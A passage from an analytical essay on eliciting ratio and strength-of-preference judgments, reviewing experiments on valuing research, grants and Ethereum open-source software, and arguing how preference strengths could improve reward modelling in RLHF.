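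The choice of reference item can also change the result when a charity takes a plain average of several people's ratios. Setting everyone's value for doubled consumption to 1 gives the most influence to the people who value lives most highly compared with income, while setting everyone's value for a life to 1 would give the most influence to those who value income most highly compared with lives.

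The donor could instead give both moral views equal influence by scaling each one so that its best option is worth 1. A and B then tie. But this has the same flaw as the ideal mode of the analytic hierarchy process, because adding an option can change how the old ones compare. Suppose option C is worth 10 times as much as A on the first view and nothing on the second. After rescaling, A averages 0.1 and B averages 0.505, which makes B about five times as good as A even though the donor's judgments of A and B haven't changed.

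The geometric mean of 10 and 0.1 is 1 in either unit, but it can't replace an expected value. If money is equally valuable in both cases, the geometric mean doesn't show that A's expected value is 5.05 times B's.

Relative value functions have the same problem. Their code has to set some item to 1, and anyone who then averages the values is treating that item's value as certain. How much this matters depends on how wide the ranges are. If the logarithm of a ratio is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the averages calculated with each item as the unit differ by a factor of exp(σ²). For the two conferences, σ is about 0.42 and the factor is 1.2. For conference A and essay A, σ is about 1.4, so the conference is worth 266 essays on average if the essay is the unit, but 38 if the conference is.

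## What happened when experts valued research and software in ratios?

A few groups of experts have tried using ratios to judge the value of research and free software. Funders in these areas rarely have results they can count, so they usually have to guess, in a single judgment, what a paper or piece of software achieved and how much that matters. A health agency, by contrast, can count the deaths a program averts before anyone has to say what averting a death is worth.

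In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) had six researchers use the 2021 app to compare the value of 15 documents, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Shannon's paper on information theory. The researchers belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, and Sempere expected the group to grant several million dollars over the years. Each spent one to two hours on the task. Sempere hoped that their combined answers would be good enough to define a unit of research value. Forecasters could then predict how the group would rate a new project, and funders could pay accordingly. The answers were too inconsistent for this, so Sempere decided to first look for better ways of asking.

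### Similar orders, very different ratios

The six researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders. One exception was Linch Zhang, who ranked one of his own posts much higher than the others did, though he rated another of his posts lower than most of them did.

The researchers could not have contradicted themselves about the order, because the app skips any pair of documents whose order already follows from earlier answers. It sorts small groups of documents and merges them into larger ones, which takes at most 45 of the 105 possible comparisons for 15 documents. Skipping pairs saves time, but it also prevents the answers from forming a cycle, so the consistent orders are no evidence that the researchers' preferences were free of cycles.

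The experts differed far more in their ratios than in how they ranked the items. Fin Moorhouse valued the best document about 126,000 times as highly as the worst, a span of 5.1 orders of magnitude. Gavin Leech's values spanned 12.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4 trillion to one. The average span was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Leech defended a range of this size in the comments by comparing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with a stub of a wiki article. Leech argued that the book has 100,000 times as many readers, concerns an issue at least 1,000 times as important, and makes 1,000 times as many new points, for a combined difference of 11 orders of magnitude. Another commenter pointed to an essay arguing that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times in cost-effectiveness. The two claims are compatible because a book takes years to write and a stub takes minutes, so their value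 can differ much more than their value per hour of work.

Some of the variation may only reflect how each person uses numbers. If Leech and Moorhouse had the same opinions and differed only in this way, Leech would say about 300 times wherever Moorhouse said "10 times". Commenters suggested rescaling everyone's logarithms to the same spread, which would remove these differences along with any real differences in spread. Sempere preferred to convert each person's values into shares of that person's total. This gives everyone equal influence overall, but someone whose values span trillions may give nearly all of their influence to one document.

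The researchers' multipliers also contradicted each other. Misha Yagudin judged one document to be worth twice as much as a second, the second 100 times as much as a third, and the third twice as much as a fourth. These answers imply that the first was worth 400 times as much as the fourth, but Yagudin's direct answer was 33. Ordinary noise could explain the gap. After removing outliers, Moss estimated that one researcher's answers were typically off by a factor of 2.4. If Yagudin's four answers had independent errors of that size, the implied and direct values would differ by a factor of 12 or more about 15 percent of the time.

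Leech tried to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but for one pair of documents, one set of comparisons implied a ratio of 10 and another implied 50,000. Errors of the size Moss estimated would almost never produce such a large gap.

Sempere combined conflicting answers into one value by taking every steadily rising or falling chain of comparisons from a document to the reference item, multiplying the ratios along each chain, and taking the geometric mean of the results. Chains that imply 60, 20 and 25 give a value of about 31. This method gives a chain of three answers the same weight as one direct answer, even though any of the three could be wrong. Least squares on the logarithms of the ratios handles this better.

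Some participants weren't sure whether "value" meant the difference a document made compared with its never having existed, its total value, or its Shapley value, which divides credit among everyone whose contribution was needed. Zhang raised a deeper problem that better wording wouldn't fix. Most of a document's effect depends on whether some specific thing happened, such as a funder making a better decision because of a report, and Zhang had little intuition about that without thinking hard about each case.

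### Valuing the same grants twice

Sempere's next experiment defined value more carefully. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) covers nine grants from the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Six researchers, four of whom had taken part before, estimated how much more good one grant had done than another. They were valuing the grant rather than the project, so a grant to an excellent project might be worth little if the project would have found the money elsewhere. They gave each answer as a range meant to contain the true ratio 90 percent of the time.

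Each researcher was supposed to value the grants by two methods, though one used only the first, which was the app. In the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and then compared the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. In many cases, a researcher's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap.

Two well-judged 90 percent ranges should fail to overlap at most 20 percent of the time, because each misses the true value only 10 percent of the time and they must overlap if both contain it. Sempere thought the ranges were generally too narrow, and many covered only about one order of magnitude. The software may also have contributed, because it combined answers using geometric means, which broke down when a researcher thought a grant might have done harm.

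The researchers then saw both sets of results and gave a single best guess for each grant, which Sempere rescaled to add up to 100. One researcher gave 71 to a grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI and 21.2 to the next best, a ratio of about 3.3. About a month after the first estimates, the group spent an hour discussing the grants one by one. They then divided roughly 100 units of value among the grants, which some of them found less painful than comparing pairs.

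After the discussion, the researchers mostly agreed. All six of their ranges for one grant overlapped, but overlap is a lenient test of agreement. One researcher's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost any other. Another's ran from −16 to 54, which allows for the grant being harmful, while a third's started at 48.

It's also hard to tell how much the discussion helped. The striking disagreement beforehand was between one person's two methods, so it can't be compared directly with the later agreement between different people. There was also no second group that revised its estimates without talking, for comparison. Since the researchers all knew what the others thought, they may have learned facts from each other or deferred to whoever sounded most confident. Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy and suggests having a separate group value the same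 grants independently.

Leech had proposed discussing the largest disagreements after the first experiment, reasoning that most of them probably came from facts that one person knew and another didn't. For example, two people may value a bestseller differently because only one knows how few of its buyers read it. Another commenter warned that reviewers who share their opinions sometimes give more weight to each other's criticism than to each other's praise, which favours safe projects. Keeping everyone's first answers is an easy safeguard, since funders can then see how much each person's answers changed and in which direction.

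For important decisions, Sempere came to prefer estimating a grant's effects step by step. For the Oxford grant, he supposes a 12 percent chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30 percent chance that it is built in Britain if so, and a 90 percent chance that the company DeepMind builds it in that case. He also supposes that the grant's recipients would then raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 percent. He calculates that the grant lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.081 percentage points. But 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 is 0.162 percent, so he seems to have multiplied by the initial 50 percent as well.

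That mistake is a point in favour of his method, because a reader can find it, whereas nobody could find a similar mistake behind a bare "3.3 times as valuable". But explicit models can be just as unstable. When Sempere replaced his single numbers with ranges, the answer rose to 0.52 percent.

Each grant took between 2.6 and 4.9 hours to rate, counting everybody's time. Sempere recommends quick ratio judgments for small decisions, for finding disagreements, and for grants that nobody would otherwise evaluate. He also thinks ratios might still be a good format for storing values, as relative value functions do, even if asking people for quick ratios works badly.

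### How many researchers is a better policy worth?

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how blog readers with experience in AI alignment valued different ways of reducing AI risk. The organizer kept 50 of the 61 responses and excluded most of the others for failing a comprehension question. The reference item was one extra researcher trained by a program like MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Another item was $1 million given to a good grantmaker, and the median answer put the value of one extra researcher at $125,000.

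Readers of the results worked out other ratios between the medians, which together imply the following values.

| Item | Value in extra researchers |
|---|---|
| Typical policy worker | 0.7 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 |
| Good maker of explanatory videos | 2 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 |
| Extraordinary policy worker | 15 |
| A big AI company's safety policy improving by 5 percentage points | 20 |
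| US AI policy improving by 5 percentage points | 65 |

One reader found it absurd to value a better AI policy for the whole US government at only about 32 video makers. Others replied that nobody knew what improving policy by 5 percentage points meant, or that a few million dollars for a good think tank might improve policy that much.

Respondents compared everything with one researcher, so they never saw the ratio of policy to videos that their answers implied, and those answers couldn't contradict each other. If asked directly to compare policy with videos, they might have given a very different number. Some might also have revised their answers if they had seen the implied ratio, which is a reason to show people these ratios before they finish.

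Ratios between medians can also misrepresent the group. Suppose three people value A at 1, 10 and 100 researchers, and B at 10, 100 and 1 respectively. Both medians are 10, so A and B look equally valuable, yet two of the three people think B is worth ten times as much as A.

The survey's figure was roughly $100,000, but someone familiar with MATS commented that adding one person to a cohort costs four to five times less than that. The respondents could still be right, because a thing can be worth far more than it costs. People also disagreed about whether an extra trainee would be as good as an average one.

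### Paying for Ethereum's software

The largest of these experiments, Deep Funding, was used to decide real payments. Ethereum, a blockchain platform, relies on thousands of pieces of open-source software, most of which earn nothing. In late 2024 its co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed Deep Funding as a way to divide money among them without having experts judge every project. Contestants, mostly using AI, propose a weight for each project. Jurors compare a small sample of pairs, saying which project is more valuable to Ethereum and how many times more valuable it is, and the organizers use those answers to score the proposals.

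For example, if a juror says that one project is worth 4 times as much as another and a contestant gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.1, the contestant's ratio is 2. The error is ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69, and its square is 0.48. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, describe a later version with a prediction market, where traders profit by moving a project's price towards the weight that the jury's answers eventually imply. The market fits those weights with a Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so one extreme answer affects the result less.

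Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 judgments. Thirty of them compared 35 core projects, such as programming languages and the programs that run the network. The other 21 compared 144 of the dependencies, the more varied pieces of software that those projects rely on. When exactly two jurors judged the same pair, they chose the same project in 63 percent of the 60 core pairs and 89 percent of the 28 dependency pairs.

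Jurors choosing at random would agree half the time, so 63 percent is not much agreement. We would expect about that much if each juror picked the more popular of two core projects 75 percent of the time. For dependencies, the equivalent of that 75 percent is 94 percent. Many of the dependency comparisons were probably easy, because dependencies range from essential cryptography to minor scripting tools.

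*The Pairwise Paradigm*, an essay on funding by comparisons, concludes from these data that juries should normally say only which project is better, because they agreed on direction much more than on ratios. That's a reasonable default for a large, untrained crowd, but the comparison isn't quite fair. People will nearly always agree more often on direction, because it has only two possible answers while a multiplier has hundreds. The essay also mentions a senior member of the Ethereum community who already had clear views about the right weights and found them harder to express by comparing pairs.

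The organizers considered dropping the multiplier but kept it because, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, money might otherwise be spread too evenly, which would reward anyone who split one project into several.

In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez, a contestant, analysed 407 of the jury's comparisons. No juror's choices formed a cycle, but some jurors' multipliers were inconsistent with each other. Gasquez concluded that jurors aren't very good at judging how strong their preferences are.

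The lack of cycles is only weak evidence that jurors were consistent, because most of them had almost no opportunity to contradict themselves. The median juror made 12 comparisons. If the app picked pairs at random from about 45 projects, that juror had about a 2 percent chance of comparing all three pairs in at least one set of three projects.

One juror, who supplied 17 of the 407 comparisons, also used such extreme multipliers that removing those answers changed the projects' weights by 34 percent on average. Removing any other juror's answers changed them by less than 6 percent. In *Deep Funding*, a later set of notes, Gasquez adds that the choice of fitting formula greatly affects the payments. Gasquez also reports that one collection of technical proposals got a weight of 30 percent in the trial, which jurors found unreasonable.

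In the trial, the organizers divided the money using the winning contestant's weights. But contestants had competed to predict the jury, so the winning weights agreed with the jurors and were not necessarily accurate.

### Did the jurors exaggerate?

Allan Niemerg, who later took over the jury's software, concludes in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors overestimated differences by a factor of about 3. He reports that the median multiplier in the trial was 5, but the weights that best fitted all the answers had a median ratio of only 1.8.

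But fitting also shrinks ratios when people disagree about which item is more valuable. If one juror says that A is 5 times as valuable as B and another says that B is 5 times as valuable as A, the best-fitting ratio is 1, even if neither juror exaggerated.

Niemerg also found that jurors disagreed about direction 40 percent of the time, which is enough to estimate the size of this effect. If a share p of jurors prefers the more popular project in each pair, two jurors will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This equals 0.4 when p is about 0.72. If everyone says "5 times", whichever project they prefer, averaging the logarithms gives a ratio of

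5^(p − (1 − p)) = 5^0.45 ≈ 2.1.

So disagreement about direction could reduce the ratio from 5 to 2.1 even if nobody exaggerated. More realistically, some pairs are further apart than others, and jurors' multipliers vary. If those distances and multipliers both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the same amount of disagreement gives a median ratio of about 2.4. On that scale, disagreement would explain between 70 and 87 percent of the gap between 5 and 1.8.

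These estimates are rough and also depend on the fitting formula, but they suggest that most of the "inflation" is disagreement. The rest could be exaggeration, perhaps because jurors who see a slight difference feel they should say at least "2 times".

Neither the gap between 5 and 1.8 nor Saaty's consistency ratio would reveal exaggeration if all the jurors squared the true ratios. To detect that, the organizers would need to ask jurors for a ratio that the organizers can check, such as the ratio of two projects' download counts.

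Although the median ratio was 1.8, one juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Niemerg reports that this answer, combined with the others, gave Solidity about a quarter of all the money. The juror may not have intended that result, since the app never showed the consequences of an answer.

### An AI's answer next to the question

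Niemerg built a jury tool, Verdict, for a round that would divide $350,000 among 98 projects and the software they depend on. Jurors first pick the three projects they consider most valuable and then get seven others at random, which they can swap. For each pair, the tool shows AI-written summaries of both projects. It also shows which project an AI model would choose, what multiplier it would give, and why. Jurors can skip pairs they don't feel qualified to judge.

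Jurors liked the summaries best, and the summaries are useful because hardly anyone knows all 98 projects. The suggested multipliers are riskier. Niemerg intended them as a "calibration anchor", an informed opinion that jurors could accept or reject. But in the experiment with hidden weights, changing the largest example in the instructions from 4 to 32 more than doubled people's average ratio for the same pair. A multiplier suggested for the pair being judged could well have a stronger effect.

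The suggestions aren't much of a second opinion either. Niemerg first had a language model imitate the most active jurors, but it tended to choose whichever project came first and to give round multipliers such as 5. He then calculated an answer for each pair from an existing set of weights by Gasquez, and told the model to disagree with that answer less than 10 percent of the time. The AI that wrote the summaries also had access to each project's rank in those weights and adjusted its language to match, so the two summaries and the recommendation that a juror reads all reflect the same ranking.

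If jurors move towards that ranking, they will agree more with each other and with any contestant who uses similar weights, whether or not the ranking is right. Niemerg doesn't report a comparison between jurors who saw the suggestions and those who didn't. Hiding the suggestions from a random half of the jurors, or showing them only after jurors give a first answer, would measure the effect.

For dependencies, Verdict shows a project's maintainers a table of weights already filled in by AI, rather than pairs to compare, and they correct the weights they think are wrong. A typical maintainer might change four to seven entries in a list of up to 70. Several said the AI had found the most important dependencies, and one raised a dependency's weight because of upcoming work that the AI didn't know about. Few corrections could mean that the weights were good, or that people got tired of checking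 them. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a contestant named Anas assumed that most jurors would edit only a few values and so based a prediction mainly on the pre-filled weights, an approach that can help contestants if jurors do anchor on those weights.

Better software didn't bring in many jurors. After about three months, around 20 people had finished the whole process. The best answers came from sessions where an organizer talked through the choices with a maintainer. Niemerg recommends requiring every project to supply at least one juror before it can receive money. Those jurors would know their own software well, but they would have a financial reason to overrate it.

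A committee of three reviews the answers and accepts only those with strong written reasons. This may remove careless judgments, but it could also remove unusual opinions that are correct, and it gives three people a lot of power over a system meant to avoid central control.

In a status update, the organizers reported about 500 evaluations from 50 people, including 200 comparisons of main projects. They planned to publish the judgments and settle the payments at the end of the next funding round run by Gitcoin, the scheme's host. Gasquez's new entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describes the jury's signal as even sparser and weaker than in the trial. One version of his model relied more on which project won than on the multipliers.

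Another entry in that thread compared the jury's weights with PageRank, which ranks a project highly if many other highly ranked projects depend on it. The rank correlation was −0.13. Jurors gave the highest values to technical specifications and the programs that run the network, which few other projects depend on but all of Ethereum needs. PageRank therefore seems a poor measure of value here, and it can't show whether the jury's multipliers were accurate.

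### Ranking research questions

Sempere's researchers judged finished documents and grants. A funder deciding what to study next has to value unanswered questions, which adds uncertainty about whether anyone will answer them.

In global health, experts often rank research questions with a method from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. They take one question at a time and say whether it meets criteria, such as being answerable and likely to reduce disease. A yes counts as 1, a no as 0 and "undecided" as 0.5, and a question's score is the average. These are absolute scores on a very short scale. Two questions with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 might differ in value by a factor of 1.5 or 100.

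The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research publicly, also asks them to rate papers. *Unjournal data update* (Reinstein, 2025) reports 95 evaluations of 49 papers. Commenting on Sempere's first experiment, David Reinstein argued that a study's value depends on how much it improves decisions, and that you can't calculate it by multiplying the chance that the study's claim is true by how much the claim would matter.

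Valuing research by how much it improves decisions gives it a natural zero, because a study that couldn't change any decision is worth 0. Suppose a foundation can fund program A, which is worth 10, or program B, which is equally likely to be worth 4 or 20. Without research it should choose B, which is worth 12 on average. If a study reveals B's true value first, the foundation can choose B when it is worth 20 and A when B is worth 4, for an average of 15. The study is therefore worth 3. Since the scale has a zero, ratios between research questions are meaningful, though most people would struggle to estimate them without working through the decision.

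None of these projects compared ratios with scores. The health researchers and The Unjournal collect only ratings, while Sempere and Deep Funding collected only multipliers. A fair test would randomly assign experts either to rate a set of research questions or to compare them by ratios, and would give both groups the same information and time. If the set included questions that other researchers had since answered, the organizers could check both groups' values against how much the answers had changed funders' decisions.

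## Does strength of preference help to specify what an AI should aim for?

AI companies collect value judgments by the thousand, and nearly all of them are binary comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. The companies then train their language models to give answers that people would pick. Training usually involves trade-offs, because a model that improves on some prompts may get worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum argue that companies therefore need to know how much better one answer is than another, and they collected thousands of such judgments to test the idea.

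### Learning a reward from choices

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company first trains a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single number, the reward, for each answer to a prompt. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer's reward is the logarithm of its strength. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's choices as probable as possible. A reward gap of 1 means a 73 percent chance that a person picks the higher-reward answer, and a gap of 3 means 95 percent. The company then trains the language model to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

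Only the difference between two answers' rewards matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and a reward of 12 doesn't show that an answer is good. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), therefore warns against interpreting raw rewards as absolute utilities.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and calculates a reward from the language model's own probabilities:

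reward = β × ln(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability before training).

The number β controls how far training can move the model. Training raises the probability of the answers people picked relative to those they rejected. If β is 0.1 and training doubles one answer's probability and halves the other's, the gap between their rewards becomes 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14.

### Two models and two prompts

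Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model using only binary comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a company can release one of two models, which are identical except that model 1 answers a medical question better and model 2 writes a better birthday poem. Two developers agree on which medical answer and which poem are better, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about the poem.

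Both developers would make exactly the same choices between answers. A training method that uses only those choices must select the same model for both, so it selects the wrong model for one. More choices of this kind don't help, because the developers agree on all of them.

The proof is correct, but it only shows that such failures are possible, not how common or serious they are. It also doesn't apply to other kinds of binary comparison. Asking each developer which model she prefers would settle the matter with one question. But this is impractical for real models, since deciding between two of them might take someone weeks, according to Whitfill and Slocum.

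A less demanding option is to ask which of two preferences is stronger, as in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), where the two preferences can be about different prompts. The developers would disagree about whether the better medical answer or the better poem is the bigger improvement. The reward model then has to score the answers in the stronger preference further apart than those in the weaker one.

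Ranking improvements by size still isn't enough when one improvement competes with several others. Suppose one model fixes a medical error, which is worth 100, and another makes two improvements in style, which are worth 0.2 each. The medical fix is better, by 100 to 0.4. If it were worth only 0.3, it would still be worth more than either style improvement alone, but less than the two together. The order of the improvements is the same in both cases, so the developer needs to know their sizes.

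### Paying for the better answer

Whitfill and Slocum measured those sizes by willingness to pay, a difference judgment in which people state the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one.

Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers. They said that giving a strength of preference took about 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing the better answer. In one pair with a high strength, 6.34, the better answer listed several programming data structures, and the worse one was just a spreadsheet error message. A pair with a strength of 0.13 had two reasonable explanations of the term "nuclear family", one more formal than the other.

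If w is the amount for answer A over answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the answers' rewards, training minimizes the sum, over all pairs, of

(r(A) − r(B) − w)².

With enough accurate amounts, the reward gaps match the true gaps in value, so adding up the rewards across prompts identifies the best model. Whitfill and Slocum also adapted DPO to use this squared error.

At the start of training, when the rewards are equal, a pair worth $10 has a hundred times as much influence as a pair worth $0.10, whereas with binary comparisons every pair has the same influence. This difference is intended, but it also means a labeler who types 1,000 instead of 10 does far more damage than one who clicks the wrong answer.

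### Did the amounts improve the models?

One experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, which made it practical to ask labelers which model they preferred overall. For each prompt, the labelers also said which response they preferred and by how much. Training on the amounts selected the model they preferred overall in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for training on the choices.

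The two methods selected different models in only 48 cases. In 12 of these, a labeler liked the models equally, so both methods counted as right. In the other 36, the amounts were right 32 times and the choices 4 times.

This is good evidence that the amounts are coherent, since the amounts for separate prompts usually add up to the right preference between whole models. But the labelers supplied both the amounts and the preferences between models, so it doesn't show that the amounts are accurate. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the advantage.

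Whitfill and Slocum then ran a simulation in which scores from an existing reward model stood in for human values. Training on the exact gaps between scores improved the language model's average reward by 50 percent more than training only on which score was higher. It also produced better results after 2,000 steps than the other method did after 14,000. They conclude that strengths of preference would be worth collecting even if they could afford only a tenth as much data. That goes too far, because the simulation compared a seventh as many steps, not a tenth, and its gaps contained no human error. They had also tuned the reward model on their own willingness-to-pay data, so it wasn't an independent standard. The simulation shows roughly how much strengths could help if people reported them perfectly.

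The final experiment trained a small language model on the labelers' real answers.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked as people ranked them | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance (rated by an AI) | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
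| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The method using amounts did better on important pairs and worse on style, which is the intended trade-off. However, random guessing would rank 50 percent of the pairs correctly, so neither method learned much about people's preferences overall. The results also depend heavily on β, which was 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, the method using amounts ranked 65 percent of held-out pairs correctly, and the method using choices ranked 50 percent correctly. At 0.25, both ranked only 34 percent correctly, which is worse than chance.

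The 55 percent increase on Arena-Hard amounts to only about two more wins per hundred, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error. The two methods scored almost equally on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which is unsurprising because knowing which improvements matter most doesn't teach a model new facts.

Whitfill and Slocum also report that a model trained on amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the first model was trained to predict amounts. Suppose the amounts are random, either $1 or $3, and both models always pick the better answer. A model trained on amounts would learn to predict $2 every time, for an average squared error of 1. A model trained on choices has no information about the scale of the amounts and might predict $4 every time, for an average squared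 error of 5. The first model's error is 80 percent lower, even though the amounts contain no information about strength of preference. Giving the amounts the same spread as typical Bradley-Terry rewards, as they did for training, reduces this problem, but measuring the correlation between predicted and actual amounts would have been a fairer test.

### What the amounts assume

Whitfill and Slocum defend using hypothetical payments by citing research that found them fairly similar to real ones. If everyone doubled every amount, the best model would stay the same, but it could change if people exaggerated the value of some improvements more than others. For example, a labeler who would pay $5 for a medical correction might say $50 because it sounds responsible, while accurately reporting that she would pay $1 for a better poem.

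Assuming that every dollar has the same value is reasonable for small amounts, but someone with $1,000 in savings can't pay $100,000 to avoid dangerous advice, however much she wants to. The amounts people would pay may therefore understate the value of the largest improvements, which are the ones that are most important to identify.

A third problem is that labelers use money differently, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this by proving that multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't change which model is best. But the proof only covers using one constant for the whole dataset, and they used a different one for each labeler. Suppose one labeler gives $10, $20 and $30 for medical corrections and another gives $1, $2 and $3 for better poems. After rescaling, the two sets are identical, so the better poems count as much as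 the medical corrections. This is less of a problem if each labeler judges a similar mix of prompts, but the rescaling still assumes that all labelers care equally strongly.

When several labelers judged the same small set of pairs, they agreed about 67 percent of the time. This figure probably refers to which answer was better, so they may have agreed even less about how much better it was.

### When multipliers would work as well

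Money isn't essential to the argument. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two sets of rewards, r and r′, always favor the same models if and only if

r′(x, y) = a × r(x, y) + b(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and a is positive. In other words, we can multiply every reward by the same number and add a different constant for each prompt. This determines which ratios have a meaning.

Suppose a medical correction raises the value of an answer from −90 to 10, and an edit raises the value of a poem from 5 to 5.2. The improvements are 100 and 0.2, so the correction is worth 500 times as much as the edit. If we double every value and then add 1,000 to the medical ones, the medical answers are worth 820 and 1,020, and the poems are worth 10 and 10.4. The improvements are now 200 and 0.4, so their ratio is still 500. But the ratio of the better medical answer's value to the better poem's has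 risen from about 1.9 to about 98.

Ratios of improvements are enough to identify the best model. An evaluator can set one improvement to 1 and state the others as multiples of it, without using dollars. Ratios of the answers' total values are enough only if those values are measured from a common zero, such as the value of giving no answer. Without one, if an answer is "three times as valuable" as another, the improvement could be worth 2 (from 1 to 3) or 200 (from 100 to 300). Asking about improvements also works for harmful answers, because replacing a very harmful answer with a slightly harmful one is still a gain.

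The same distinction applies to binary comparisons between answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons between answers to the same prompt, though it used simulated judgments. People comparing a good poem with a good medical answer would need to know what baseline to judge each one against.

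Whitfill and Slocum collected some ratio judgments. They told some labelers to count a reference improvement as 1 and value the others relative to it, but they combined these answers with the dollar amounts to get more data, so their results don't show which question works better. One advantage of multipliers is that a labeler's savings don't limit them, but people may use large multipliers as inconsistently as they do when judging loudness. Researchers could ask both questions about the same prompts and check which answers better predict people's preferences between whole models.

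### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Simpler labels for strength are older. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), people rated the preferred answer as slightly better, better or much better, recorded as 1, 2 and 3. An earlier method by Touvron and colleagues subtracts such a number from the reward gap before calculating the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, so the reward model needs a larger gap to get the same loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced a scaled loss, which instead multiplies the ordinary loss by the number, so a "much better" counts as much as three ordinary comparisons.

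For example, if the reward gap is 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31. For a "much better" answer, subtracting 3 from the gap raises the loss to 2.13, while multiplying the loss by 3 raises it to 0.94. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) multiplies the loss because this had worked better in earlier tests than subtracting from the gap or using the ordinary loss.

As in the analytic hierarchy process, people choose the words, but researchers assign the numbers. If a medical correction is worth 500 times as much as an edit to a poem, recording them as 3 and 1 loses most of the difference. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses equal steps by default.

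*ResponseRank* (2025), which infers strength from indirect signals, reviews several more precise methods that ask for it directly. One lets people move a slider between the two answers. Another, by Papadimitriou and Brown, has people sort items into levels such as good, acceptable and dangerous, then compare the gaps between levels. Someone might say that the gap between acceptable and dangerous is twice the gap between good and acceptable. This is a ratio judgment about improvements, the kind the theorem requires. The method needs only a few such judgments for the whole dataset, but it treats every dangerous answer as equally bad.

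More detailed labels may also be less stable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators rated three pairs of requests, each pair with the same meaning but different wording. Across the three pairs, 16.7 percent of annotators rated the two wordings more than 30 points apart, and 24.2 percent did so for a request about a nuclear reactor. The annotators were rating single requests, not giving multipliers, but if technical terms make a request seem more alarming, they could also affect how many times worse people think one answer is than another.

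### Strong preferences in a mixed group

Whitfill and Slocum try to satisfy only the developer's preferences, so they don't have to weigh one person's against another's. In practice, companies combine choices from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that if those people differ in ways that aren't included in the reward model's input, training ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to DPO.

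Borda counts give too little weight to very strong preferences. Suppose someone's values for the possible answers follow a bell curve. An answer two standard deviations above average beats 97.7 percent of the alternatives, and an answer four standard deviations above average beats 99.997 percent. The second answer is twice as far above average, but its Borda count is hardly any higher.

This can lead to the wrong choice even when everyone answers truthfully. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example with three strategies and three prompts, where a model has to use the same strategy for every prompt. The values below fit that example. On each prompt, the best strategy gets 2 Borda points, the middle one 1 and the worst 0.

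| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Strategy C is worth the most overall, but training on choices would select A, because C is not the best on any prompt. If the columns were three people instead of three prompts, choosing A would slightly please two of them and leave the third with nothing.

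How bad can this get? *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a limit that depends on how sharply people's choices respond to value. If everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and s measures this sharpness, the best answer's average value is at most

(s/2 × (1 + exp(−s)) ÷ (1 − exp(−s)))²

times that of the answer with the highest Borda count. With s at 1, people prefer the best possible answer to the worst 73 percent of the time, and the limit is 1.17. With s at 5, they do so 99.3 percent of the time, and the limit is 6.4. The guarantee is weaker for careful people because their choices contain less noise, and the noise is what shows how close two answers are.

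Strength of preference would help to specify what an AI should aim for only if people reported it honestly and their answers were comparable. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand how a company combines choices can influence the result through their labels. Asking for ratios would make this easier, because anyone could answer "a thousand times better" to get their way.

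### A language model's own exchange rates

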